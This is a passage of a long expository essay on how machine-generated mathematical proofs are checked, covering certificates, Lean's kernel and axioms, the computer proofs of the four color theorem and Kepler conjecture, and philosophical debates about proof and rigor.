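# Verifying machine-generated proofs, and whether reasoning must be derived from axioms to be checked

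## Finding a proof and checking one

Verifying a machine-generated proof means establishing that a mathematical proof found or written by a computer program is correct. The subject goes back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem with a computer that worked through more cases than anyone could repeat by hand. It has since become a practical problem, because AI systems now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. In one project, a machine took two weeks to translate a known proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into more than 200,000 lines of formal proof. Verification is possible because a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what a check requires. Some hold that a machine's reasoning can be checked only once it is written as a step-by-step derivation from axioms, the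 statements that a theory accepts without proof. Others accept a calculation, a table of published data or a careful reading by experts instead.

### A factorization

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers of the form 2^p − 1 that he thought were prime. The list included 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. PrimePages' *193707721* records that Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that this number is not prime. He did so without finding its factors. His test shows only whether a number is prime, so anyone who doubts the result has to run the test again.

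The factors came from a mathematician at Columbia University, Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*. He first collected numbers that occur as remainders when 2^67 − 1 divides a perfect square, because each of them rules out about half of the possible factors. With these he sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers and found nothing. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, x² − y², since any such expression splits into (x + y)(x − y). Conditions on the remainders of x narrowed it to the values 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and k = 287 turned out to work. That gave x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, and hence

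2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

A person can check this with one long multiplication, without the remainders, the sifting or the squares. Dr. Thursday (2006), in *Cole's Paper on M67*, reproduces the mathematician E. T. Bell's account of the New York meeting where Cole presented the result. According to Bell, Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on the board, multiplied the two factors beside it, and sat down without having spoken. Bell also reports that when he asked Cole in 1911 how long the work had taken, Cole said "three years of Sundays." Cole's paper gives no duration, so the figure rests on Bell's memory of a conversation, but it is clear from the paper that the search was not quick.

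Computer scientists call data of this kind a certificate, meaning something published with an answer that lets a simple program confirm it. A certificate confirms exactly one claim. For example, Cole's multiplication establishes that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but confirming that the two factors are prime requires a separate check. Some quick checks work by random sampling and leave a small, calculable chance of error.

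### Formal proofs and prose proofs

For most theorems, which cannot be checked with one multiplication, the nearest thing to a certificate is a formal proof. It starts from a list of axioms and a list of inference rules, which are fixed patterns for getting new statements from old ones. The best-known rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A formal proof is a sequence of statements ending in the theorem, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts that David Hilbert made this sort of derivability the standard of correctness for a mathematical science in his Paris lecture of 1900. By 1931 logicians had formal systems so extensive that Gödel, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, judged them to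 cover every method of proof then in use.

A program that checks a formal proof goes through its statements in order. For each one, it checks whether the statement is an axiom or follows from the cited earlier statements by the cited rule. The time this takes depends on how long the statements are, not on how much ingenuity went into choosing them, so the total time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. The relationship is only rough because long formulas take longer to compare than short ones, and some systems count a whole calculation as a single step, so one short line may require a lot of computing.

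Mathematicians rarely write formal proofs. They write prose proofs and leave out steps they expect the reader to fill in. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, quotes Gottlob Frege's 1893 complaint that it is easy to make a proof look short by skipping steps. Frege accepted this for someone who only wants to be persuaded that the theorem is true. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, give the example of the schoolbook proof that √2 is irrational, which supposes that √2 equals a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Readers immediately accept that any fraction can be written this way, but a formal proof has to prove it.

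### Why no program finds every proof

Programs that check proofs raise the question of whether programs can also find them. Hilbert and his students in Göttingen hoped for a mechanical procedure that would take any statement of a basic logical language and determine, after finitely many steps, whether it is provable. They called the problem of finding such a procedure the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no such procedure exists. Turing (1936) did so in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by first defining precisely what a computing machine is.

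The modern argument starts by supposing that some program H could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D stops exactly when it does not stop, so H cannot exist. But for any program and input, one can write a logical formula that is provable exactly when the program stops on that input. A procedure that decided provability could therefore also decide whether any program stops, so it cannot exist either.

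A search without a time limit is still possible. A program can generate every string in order of length, run the checker on each, and halt when it finds a proof of a given statement. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the program will run forever, and an observer can never tell whether to keep waiting. In a letter of about 1940, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote that he saw no essential difference between a machine that checks proofs and one that finds them. This is right if time and computing power are unlimited, because the checker is the only sophisticated part of the search.

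In March 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about how many steps a machine needs to determine whether a formula F has a proof of at most n symbols (Gödel 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). A machine can always answer this by checking every string up to that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow for the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless. Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible.

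The letter came to light only around 1989, and Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, describes its question as arguably the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check within a limit of that kind. "Does this number have a factor below one billion?" is in NP, with the factor as certificate. Gödel's question is also in NP, with the proof as certificate. Buss notes that it is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. Most specialists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) says that the field lacks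 even a viable approach, and its author expects no proof in his lifetime from people, machines or both together.

None of this prevents a machine from finding the proof of a particular theorem. In 2024 Dean and Naibo argued from the results of Church, Turing and later complexity theory that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions. But those results concern methods that work for every statement, and mathematicians study only a tiny, unusual selection of statements. Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves and grant that the questions people choose to study might be easier than most. A machine's proof of a hard theorem is therefore consistent with Church and Turing's theorem, which gives no reason to doubt the proof.

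### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Checking a proof is fast only relative to its length, and no computable function of the statement can limit the length of the shortest proof for every provable statement. If one could, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every string up to that limit, but Church and Turing proved that no program can decide this.

Gödel added in 1936 that the length of a proof depends heavily on the axioms. His speed-up theorem concerns a sequence of increasingly strong theories, beginning with Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, and second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers. Some theorems provable in one theory have far shorter proofs in the next. According to Buss, no computable function of the short proof's length gives an upper limit on the length of the long one. Gödel published no proof of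 the theorem, but others proved versions of it over the following decades, some measuring proof length in symbols and others in steps.

One example of the theorem uses the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n symbols", where T is a theory and n is a gigantic number with a brief description, such as 10 to the power 10^100. The sentence is short, and it is true if T is consistent. T can prove it, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have a length of at least some fixed power of n, which is more than anyone could write down. A stronger theory that proves T consistent can prove the same sentence in a few lines, because it is a special case of T's consistency. Logicians built such sentences for this purpose, and it is not known how often the conjectures that mathematicians care about behave like them. But the possibility means that the existence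 of a formal proof does not guarantee that anyone could ever produce it.

### One theorem in three forms

The theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even is small enough to follow from prose all the way down to what a checking program works on. In prose:

Let m and n be odd. Then m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1 for some whole numbers a and b. So m + n = 2a + 2b + 2 = 2(a + b + 1), which is even.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and have them checked. Most recent AI work in mathematics uses it, along with Mathlib, its community library of definitions and theorems. In Lean the theorem could look like this:

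```lean
def odd  (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
def even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat) : odd m → odd n → even (m + n) := by
  intro ⟨a, ha⟩ ⟨b, hb⟩
  exists a + b + 1
  omega
```

The first two lines define "odd" and "even" (the sign ∃ means "there exists", and Nat is the type of the whole numbers from 0 upward). The next line states the theorem. The last three lines are tactics, instructions that build a proof piece by piece. `intro` takes the two assumptions apart and names the number a, the fact ha that m = 2a + 1, and likewise b and hb for n. `exists` supplies a + b + 1 as the number whose double is m + n. `omega`, a small automatic procedure for this kind of arithmetic, then proves the remaining equation, m + n = 2(a + b + 1).

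The part of Lean that decides whether the proof is valid, the kernel, never sees these tactics. It receives the object that they produce, a proof term. Its outer layers amount to this:

```lean
fun hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b + 1) eqn))
```

Here hm and hn are the assumptions that m and n are odd, and `eqn` stands for a proof of the equation. The procedure `omega` generates a rather long one. A person who wrote it by hand could use four links:

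| Link | What permits it |
|---|---|
| m + n = (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) | ha and hb, with the rule that equals may replace equals |
| (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = (2a + 2b) + (1 + 1) | a library theorem on regrouping sums |
| (2a + 2b) + (1 + 1) = 2(a + b) + (1 + 1) | the distributive law, also a library theorem |
| 2(a + b) + (1 + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) | calculation from the definitions of + and × |

The two library theorems have their own proof terms, which the kernel has already checked. The prose version represents all four links with two equals signs.

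The kernel's procedure is based on an idea logicians call "propositions as types". Programming languages sort values into types, such as number or text, and reject a program that supplies text where a number belongs. In Lean, a statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the theorem as stated. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a lecture by the system's creator, uses the example of proving that 3 is odd, which requires a number k, called a witness, such that 3 = 2 × k + 1. The witness 1 works, but Lean rejects the attempt if the witness is 2.

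The checker tests the proof only against the theorem as stated. If someone carelessly defined `even` as "there is a k with n = k", every number would count as even, and a proof of the theorem would still pass. People still have to read the definitions to judge whether a formal statement has the same content as the original claim, a property called statement faithfulness.

### Lean's axioms, and how little they do

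The Lean reference manual chapter *Axioms* lists seven standard axioms. Three of them matter mathematically, and the tutorial chapter *Axioms and Computation* explains these. Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The quotient axiom (`Quot.sound`) makes two objects equal once someone has decided to treat them as the same, as 4 and 11 are on a seven-day calendar. It also implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. The axiom of choice (`Classical.choice`) supplies an object of a given kind, given only that one exists, with no method for finding it. Together, the three axioms imply the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, which Lean does not assume separately.

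The other four axioms are for bookkeeping. One of them, `sorryAx`, is used by the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and can prove any statement. The other three mark proofs that rely on Lean's entire compiler for some calculation, and not just on the much smaller kernel. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems, so a reader can see whether a proof that looks finished depends on `sorry`.

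Lean can prove a surprising amount without its three main axioms. On the Lean users' forum, Colboubrani (2025) posted a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 that depends on no axioms. It relies instead on the built-in rules of Lean's type theory for forming types, defining functions and calculating with them. Lean also uses its rule for defining types such as Nat to derive the fact that 0 is not the successor of any number, which is an axiom in Peano arithmetic. Convenient automation can bring in axioms even for simple results. The manual shows an automatic proof of a simple fact about the next odd number that uses all three.

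In *What can we prove*, Boldt (2025) asked other forum users what Lean's axioms amount to. The logician James E. Hanson replied that the line between axiom and rule is somewhat arbitrary, since one could relabel all the axioms of Peano arithmetic as rules and claim to prove theorems "without axioms". Hanson is right about checking, but the line does matter for computing, because Lean can calculate with its rules, whereas a calculation stops when it reaches an axiom. In Lean, "derived from axioms" has to mean derived from the axioms and the built-in rules together.

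### Small kernels

Lean is a large program and surely contains mistakes, but most of them can't make it accept a false theorem. The kernel checks every proof that tactics produce, however complicated the tactics are and even if an AI system wrote them. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Correctness therefore depends mainly on the kernel, which is small enough for people to study line by line.

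The design has two ancestors, Automath and LCF. N. G. de Bruijn began Automath in Eindhoven in the late 1960s as a language for writing mathematics out so completely that a simple program could check it. An Automath proof is a text, so anyone who doubts the result can write another checker and run it on the same text. Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, builds the checking into a programming language. In LCF, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the inference rules can create a theorem. A user's program may search for a proof in any way, but it must use those rules to produce the theorem, and the system need not keep the proof. HOL Light and Isabelle descend from LCF. Lean stores proof terms, as Automath did, so independent checkers can examine its proofs; de Moura points to several such kernels and invites people to submit their own.

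A kernel can still contain a soundness bug, an error that lets through a proof of a false statement, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture illustrates. Logicians call everything that must be right for a check to establish the intended result the "trusted base": the logic, the checker, the hardware and the statement. A small kernel reduces only the checker's part of that base.

An automated theorem prover searches for a formal proof by itself, whereas a proof assistant need not search at all. Dean and Naibo discuss William McCune's famous use of such a prover in the 1990s to settle the Robbins problem, a decades-old question about whether certain equations are enough to characterize Boolean algebra. In practice the two kinds of program are now combined. `omega` is a limited automated prover inside an assistant, and an AI system that writes Lean proofs is a more powerful one outside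 it. For any such combination, it is useful to ask which program searches for the proof and which one decides whether to accept it.

### Three claims about derivation

The phrase "derived from axioms" can mean any of three things when applied to a machine's result. The claim about search is that the machine found the result by applying inference rules to axioms. The claim about presentation is that the machine supplies a formal proof, however it obtained the proof. The claim about existence is that a formal proof exists and could be written out, even if nobody has done so.

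Cole's factorization satisfies only the claim about existence. He found the factors by sifting numbers and presented a multiplication, but anyone with patience could expand that multiplication into a formal proof from the axioms of arithmetic. McCune's prover satisfies all three claims, since it searched for a formal proof and delivered one. A language model that writes a Lean proof satisfies the claim about presentation, and therefore the claim about existence. Dean and Naibo class the model's methods as statistical prediction, in contrast to deduction, but the kernel checks only the proof term and would accept the same term however it was produced.

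The hardest case is a language model that writes a prose proof. The claim that a formal proof exists then rests on readers' judgment that they could fill the gaps. This judgment has a good record for proofs that experts have scrutinized. Jeremy Avigad, whom Dean and Naibo quote, observes that people who set out to formalize a theorem never doubt that it can be done, and that the errors they find are usually minor. That record comes from mathematicians' proofs, so we need to examine the cases to see whether it carries over to machine-written ones.

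Writing a known proof in a form that software can check can also take more work than expected. If a program answers a yes-or-no question quickly, a second program can answer the opposite question just as quickly by running the first and swapping yes and no. That proof takes one sentence of prose, but a post on Computational Complexity describes a failed attempt in June 2026 to get a full Lean proof of it from an AI. Some commenters replied that the formal machinery is tedious to set up but not especially hard. They are probably right, but somebody still has to set it up before Lean's kernel has anything to check.

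## The four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1852, while coloring a map of the English counties, Francis Guthrie noticed that four colors were enough to give neighboring counties different colors, and he asked whether four were enough for every map. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbors. The question stayed open for 124 years, until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken answered it. Their proof follows the plan of one that Alfred Kempe published in 1879, whose error went unnoticed for eleven years.

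### Kempe's plan

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colors and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colors suffice for every smaller map. He showed that he could assume exactly three countries meet at every corner. Let such a map have N corners, E borders and F countries, counting the area outside as a country. Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. Each border has two ends and three borders end at each corner, so 3N = 2E, and substituting this gives 6F − 2E = 12. Each border is a side of two countries, so the countries have 2E sides in total. So if we assign the number 6 − k to each country with k sides, the numbers add up to 12. At least one of them must be positive, so some country has at most five neighbors.

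Kempe then tried to show that the smallest five-color map cannot contain such a country. If the country is removed, four colors are enough for the rest of the map. If it has two or three neighbors, a color is left over for it. Suppose instead that it has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbor and every country reachable from it through only red and green countries form a chain. If this chain misses the green neighbor, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbor green and frees red. If the chain includes the green neighbor, it separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow throughout the chain that starts at the blue neighbor then leaves the yellow neighbor unchanged and frees blue.

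Kempe handled the case of five neighbors by making two swaps at once, but Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that one swap can disrupt the chain the other depends on. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Heawood was reluctant at first to report the error, partly because he found Kempe's approach elegant. The swapping method itself is sound, and every later proof of the theorem uses it.

### An unavoidable set of reducible configurations

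Mathematicians repaired Kempe's argument by looking at groups of countries instead of single ones. A configuration is a connected group of countries, and the countries around it form its ring. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest five-color map. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that might be a smallest five-color map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest five-color map would have to contain one of them, and none of them can occur in such a map. Kempe's set had four members, the countries with two, three, four and five neighbors, and his argument failed for the last one. The set in Appel and Haken's published proof had 1,482.

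Testing whether a configuration is reducible is a mechanical process. A program lists all the essentially different colorings of the ring and marks those that extend to the countries inside. It then marks those that color swaps are certain to turn into marked ones, and repeats this step until it has marked every coloring or can mark no more. If some remain unmarked, the configuration may still be reducible by a stronger method. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, describes the case that George Birkhoff settled by hand in 1913, a diamond of four pentagons with a ring of six countries. Of the ring's 31 colorings, 16 extend directly to the diamond, and swaps convert the other 15. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colorings, and Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output for one difficult configuration by hand would take about five years of 40-hour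 weeks.

To show that a set is unavoidable, Appel and Haken used discharging, a technique devised by Heinrich Heesch. It treats the numbers 6 − k as electrical charges, which add up to 12, and moves charge between countries without changing the total. Paul Wernicke's work of 1904 provides a small example. Suppose that every country in a map has at least five sides and that no pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Each pentagon starts with charge 1 and gives one fifth to each of its neighbors, all of which have seven or more sides, so it ends with zero. A seven-sided country starts at −1 and could become positive only if at least six of its seven neighbors were pentagons, but then two of those pentagons would touch. An eight-sided country starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so its charge stays negative, as do the charges of larger countries. No country ends with a positive charge,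 which is impossible because the total is still 12. So every map whose countries all have at least five sides contains two touching pentagons or a pentagon touching a hexagon.

Those two configurations form an unavoidable set, but nobody can show that they are reducible. Appel and Haken had to find better rules for moving charge by trial and error. From 1972 they repeatedly ran a discharging program, studied its output and revised it. By 1975 it was producing cleverer strategies than they would have tried themselves. They then dropped the program and worked out the final rules by hand, changing them whenever they led to a configuration they could not reduce. They also gave up on any configuration that took more than 90 minutes to check on one IBM computer, or 30 on a faster one, because replacing it was easier than waiting. They finished in June 1976, after writing 487 discharging rules,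 analyzing about 10,000 neighborhoods by hand and using 1,200 hours of time on three computers.

As with Cole's factorization, nobody has to repeat the search in order to check the result.

### Who checked the first proof

Before announcing the proof, Appel and Haken had their children help check it. Laurel Appel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days. Haken concluded that the proof was remarkably stable, because other configurations could always replace a bad one. Such replacements can fix isolated mistakes, but not an error in the program that tested reducibility, which could affect hundreds of configurations at once.

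The journal's referees guarded against that possibility. Frank Allaire, who was close to a proof of his own, tested the configurations with an independent program, while Jean Mayer worked through the discharging argument with Appel in Montpellier. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found a mistake in the proof that took Haken two weeks to correct, and false rumors spread that the proof had failed.

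Doubts persisted, mainly about the part of the proof done by hand. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof in the 1990s and gave up after a week. Wilson reports that they worried more about the discharging argument than the computing, because nobody had independently checked the whole argument. They spent a year constructing their own proof and published it in 1997. It uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and a home computer can check both halves of the proof in a few hours.

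Robertson, Sanders and colleagues acknowledge in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014) that they gave no proof of two lemmas and merely asserted that a computer had verified them. They wrote this companion paper in the 1990s and later posted it with their programs. The other companion, *Discharging cartwheels* (2014), covers the second lemma. Publishing the programs let other people run and reuse them. John Steinberger's *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009) proves the theorem again with 2,822 configurations, all of which pass the simplest test of reducibility. Readers can check his proof by running the 1997 programs on his files of configurations and rules. The files work much like a certificate, except that the program that reads them is complicated enough to need checking itself.

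### Gonthier's formal proof

Rerunning a program does not reveal programming mistakes. In *Formal Proof* (2008), Gonthier gives this as his reason for wanting a proof that the code was correct. In 2000, he and his colleagues produced one for part of the 1997 programs, using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. But such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, the formal description of what it is supposed to do, and the specification could also be wrong. Gonthier therefore decided to formalize the whole theorem, so that the specification would be an intermediate step that the rest of the proof had to use, and he finished in 2005.

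Instead of writing out the reducibility checks line by line, Gonthier defined a checking program inside Coq and proved a general lemma that any configuration for which the program returns "true" is reducible. Coq then runs the program on each of the 633 configurations. For a ring of 14 countries, this can involve checking 20,000,000 cases, which count as a single step of the proof. Coq's stored proof records the logical steps but not the calculations, so another checker must repeat them correctly.

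In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier says that the work removes the two weakest links in the earlier proof, which were checking the combinatorial arguments by hand and checking by hand that special-purpose programs do what those arguments require. A reader still has to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built it. Gonthier defends these components by arguing that none was made for the four color theorem, so people test them constantly on other work. This is a strong argument against an error peculiar to the theorem, but a soundness bug in Coq would still affect every proof that triggered it.

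A person must also still read the statement of the theorem. About 200 lines define the real numbers, maps, regions and adjacency, and Gonthier says that a reader who understands them can ignore the other 60,000. He states the theorem for any system of numbers that satisfies the usual axioms of the real numbers. He also constructs such a system and proves that all such systems have the same structure, so the axioms do not introduce a contradiction or describe some unexpected kind of number. He assumes the law of the excluded middle for the continuous statement, but the combinatorial core of the proof does not need it.

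Work on the four color theorem continues to combine prose arguments with computation. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives a new proof that also leads to a much faster way of coloring maps. In one case, there are far too many possible neighborhoods for a computer to go through, so human arguments must first reduce the number. Gonthier's check of the older proof does not establish whether those arguments are correct.

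### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Like the proof of the four color theorem, theirs reduces infinitely many possibilities to a finite list of candidates and uses computers to rule them out. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code. After several years, a panel of referees reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof, which was a judgment rather than a calculated probability, but that they could not certify all of the calculations. The proof did not appear in full until 2006.

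In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to settle the matter with a formal proof. It grew into an international collaboration and finished in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) explains that the main formal statement reduces the conjecture to three claims that need heavy computation. A computer can check this reduction in about five hours, and the collaborators verified the three claims separately. The journal version followed in 2017, according to the bibliography of *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), a critical retrospective.

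Flyspeck used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, so someone has to check that a statement proved in one means the same as the statement assumed in the other. The four color proof does not need this check. The 2009 revision named a complete proof in a single assistant as the ultimate aim. Even with two assistants, people now have much less to inspect than the referees did, and they inspect statements instead of thousands of calculations.

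### Does relying on a computer make mathematics empirical?

Philosophers began arguing about the four color proof almost as soon as it appeared. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko claimed that the four color theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori, meaning that people's knowledge of it rests partly on observation. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) sets out his reasoning. A traditional proof convinces people, can in principle be formalized, and is surveyable (a person can go through it). The four color proof is not surveyable, because nobody can work through the reducibility checks in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept those checks because experience with hardware and software has led them to trust computers. Tymoczko concluded that an experiment fills a gap in the proof and that mathematicians must change their concept of proof to allow for it.

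Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An excellent mathematician's proof does not become a new kind of proof because most colleagues find it too difficult to follow, he argued, and neither does a computer's proof that uses accepted methods. Worries about errors concern whether the proof is correct. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker granted that running a calculation has an empirical element but denied that this was new, because a person calculating with pencil and paper also relies on memory, attention and legible symbols.

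Both replies are persuasive, but they do not refute all of Tymoczko's argument. Teller is right that the concept of proof need not change. But someone who has not gone through a proof still needs a reason to believe that it exists and is correct, and for the four color theorem that reason depends partly on how machines behave. Dag Prawitz accepted this and held that the theorem is known only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. The 800 mistakes in the hand-written pages support his point about trust. Swart (1980) disagreed about the label, arguing that all mathematical truths are reasonably regarded as a priori however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

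Secco and Pereira also point out that Tymoczko uses "survey" for several things, such as taking in a proof as a whole and checking each step. A reader can follow the overall argument of Gonthier's proof, and Coq can check its steps, but no person can repeat all its calculations. Formalization therefore does not make the proof surveyable in the sense that a person can check each step. If Tymoczko is right about the 1976 proof, he is also right about Gonthier's 2005 proof and any other formal proof too long to read.

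"Partly empirical" covers two very different situations. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, observes that extensive numerical calculations suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations checked examples and left infinitely many unchecked, so the hypothesis would remain open even if every calculation were perfect. The reducibility programs checked every case in a finite list, and a separate argument showed that the list was complete. Observation therefore has to establish only that the computers ran the programs correctly.

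### Acceptance and understanding

A similar dispute arose in computer science. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using it elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. Their main target was the formal verification of computer programs. They thought such verifications were so long and dull that nobody would discuss them, so this process would never start.

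People can agree on something false, as they did with Kempe's proof. It was short and elegant, the kind of proof the social process is supposed to handle well, yet no one found its error for eleven years. Mathematicians did eventually find it through that same process, and they kept the method, which was still useful. The later proof also supports the prediction about dull material, since four capable specialists with every reason to read Appel and Haken's argument gave up within a week.

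Mathematicians could rerun programs instead of reading the steps, and later they could read Gonthier's definitions and let Coq check the steps. De Millo and colleagues did not allow for this. Confidence in Coq comes partly from a community that uses it, reports bugs and repairs them, so the social process has moved from the proof to the checker. This process can support belief in a machine's proof that nobody has read, including the 17-million-line Lean proof of 2026, but it does not produce the simplifications and new uses that come from reading a proof.

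In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston suggested that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about whether it was. Ian Stewart, whom Wilson quotes, complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Thomas published his own proof of the theorem in 1997, but a year later he wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that it was still not fully understood.

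A correct proof can be unilluminating whether a person or a machine checks it, so Thurston's point is not an objection to machine checking. Formalizing a proof can also add to understanding. To avoid arguments that rely on pictures, Gonthier represented maps by three functions on a finite set of points, which led him to what he believed was a new way of characterizing maps that can be drawn in the plane. He gained that insight by doing the formalization himself. If a machine both finds and formalizes a proof, the kernel's result is the same, but people may learn only that the theorem is true.

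### Does a prose proof stand for a derivation?

The proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture were eventually formalized, but most mathematical proofs have not been. In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni argued that an ordinary proof indicates a derivation that a machine could check, even if nobody writes it down. On this view, mathematicians agree so readily about proofs because they are all responding to the underlying derivations. The Naproche project tried to put this idea into practice with software that turns proof texts into derivations. *Interpreting Naproche* reports that the project found many ways in which parts of a text indicate formal steps, and presents this as support for Azzouni. The support is limited, since the program handles only a restricted form of English, and people wrote the texts with the program in mind.

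Yehuda Rav rejected the proposal, holding that much of mathematical reasoning depends on what its terms mean and that formal calculi cannot capture this. He had earlier argued that proofs matter for the methods and connections they contain, not only for the theorems they establish. If he meant that important proofs cannot be formalized at all, then the formal proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture count against him. His claim is more plausible if it is about what formal proofs leave out. A list of permitted steps can establish a theorem without indicating which idea made the proof work or where else that idea might apply.

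Azzouni gave up his original position in 2005, according to his later paper, when he realized that his ways of connecting prose to derivations were unlikely to make the derivations accessible to mathematicians. A derivation that nobody sees can hardly explain why people agree. This difficulty disappears when a machine writes its proof in Lean, because the kernel checks the derivation directly. The difficulty is greater when a machine writes its proof in prose, because Azzouni was explaining agreement about arguments that trained mathematicians had written and read. A language model can imitate the wording of such arguments, and wording alone is weak evidence that a corresponding derivation exists.

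In a more recent account, Yacin Hamami explains how a reader can tell whether a proof is rigorous. On Hamami's version of what philosophers call the standard view, a proof is rigorous if a mathematician could routinely translate it into a formal proof. The reader checks this without doing the translation, by breaking each step that is not obvious into smaller steps, using patterns of inference learned in training, until every remaining step is immediate. The same test applies to a machine's prose proof, however fluent it is, and a step that competent readers cannot break down counts as a gap.

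Scholars still disagree about how routine it is to translate a prose proof into a formal one. Brendan Larvor's *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* finds two views in Jeremy Avigad's work. One is that a prose proof is an abbreviated derivation. The other is that it is a different sort of thing, so translating it is a creative act. *Epistemic Value of Proof* mentions a related criticism, that the requirements for a good formal proof often differ from those for a good prose proof. Parts of Gonthier's experience support the second view. Papers on the four color theorem pass from regions of the plane to a finite graph in a sentence or two and call the step trivial, but he had to devise a new argument for it because the usual one mixed geometry with pictures and conventions that Coq could not use.

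Gonthier's success suggests that the papers were correct despite this. A failed attempt to formalize a machine's prose proof is therefore hard to interpret. The proof may contain an error, or it may be correct but formalizing it may require an idea that the prose version did not need. An expert in the subject can often tell which, but only by reading the proof.

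## Results that a calculation can check

Cole's readers could confirm his factorization with one multiplication, whatever they thought of his search. A calculation can also settle some machine results once the answer is written down. The calculation may take a second or several years of computer time.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Three positive whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. The mathematician Ronald Graham repeatedly offered $100 for an answer. The best coloring known before 2016 covered the numbers from 1 to 7,664. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that a coloring exists for the numbers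 from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

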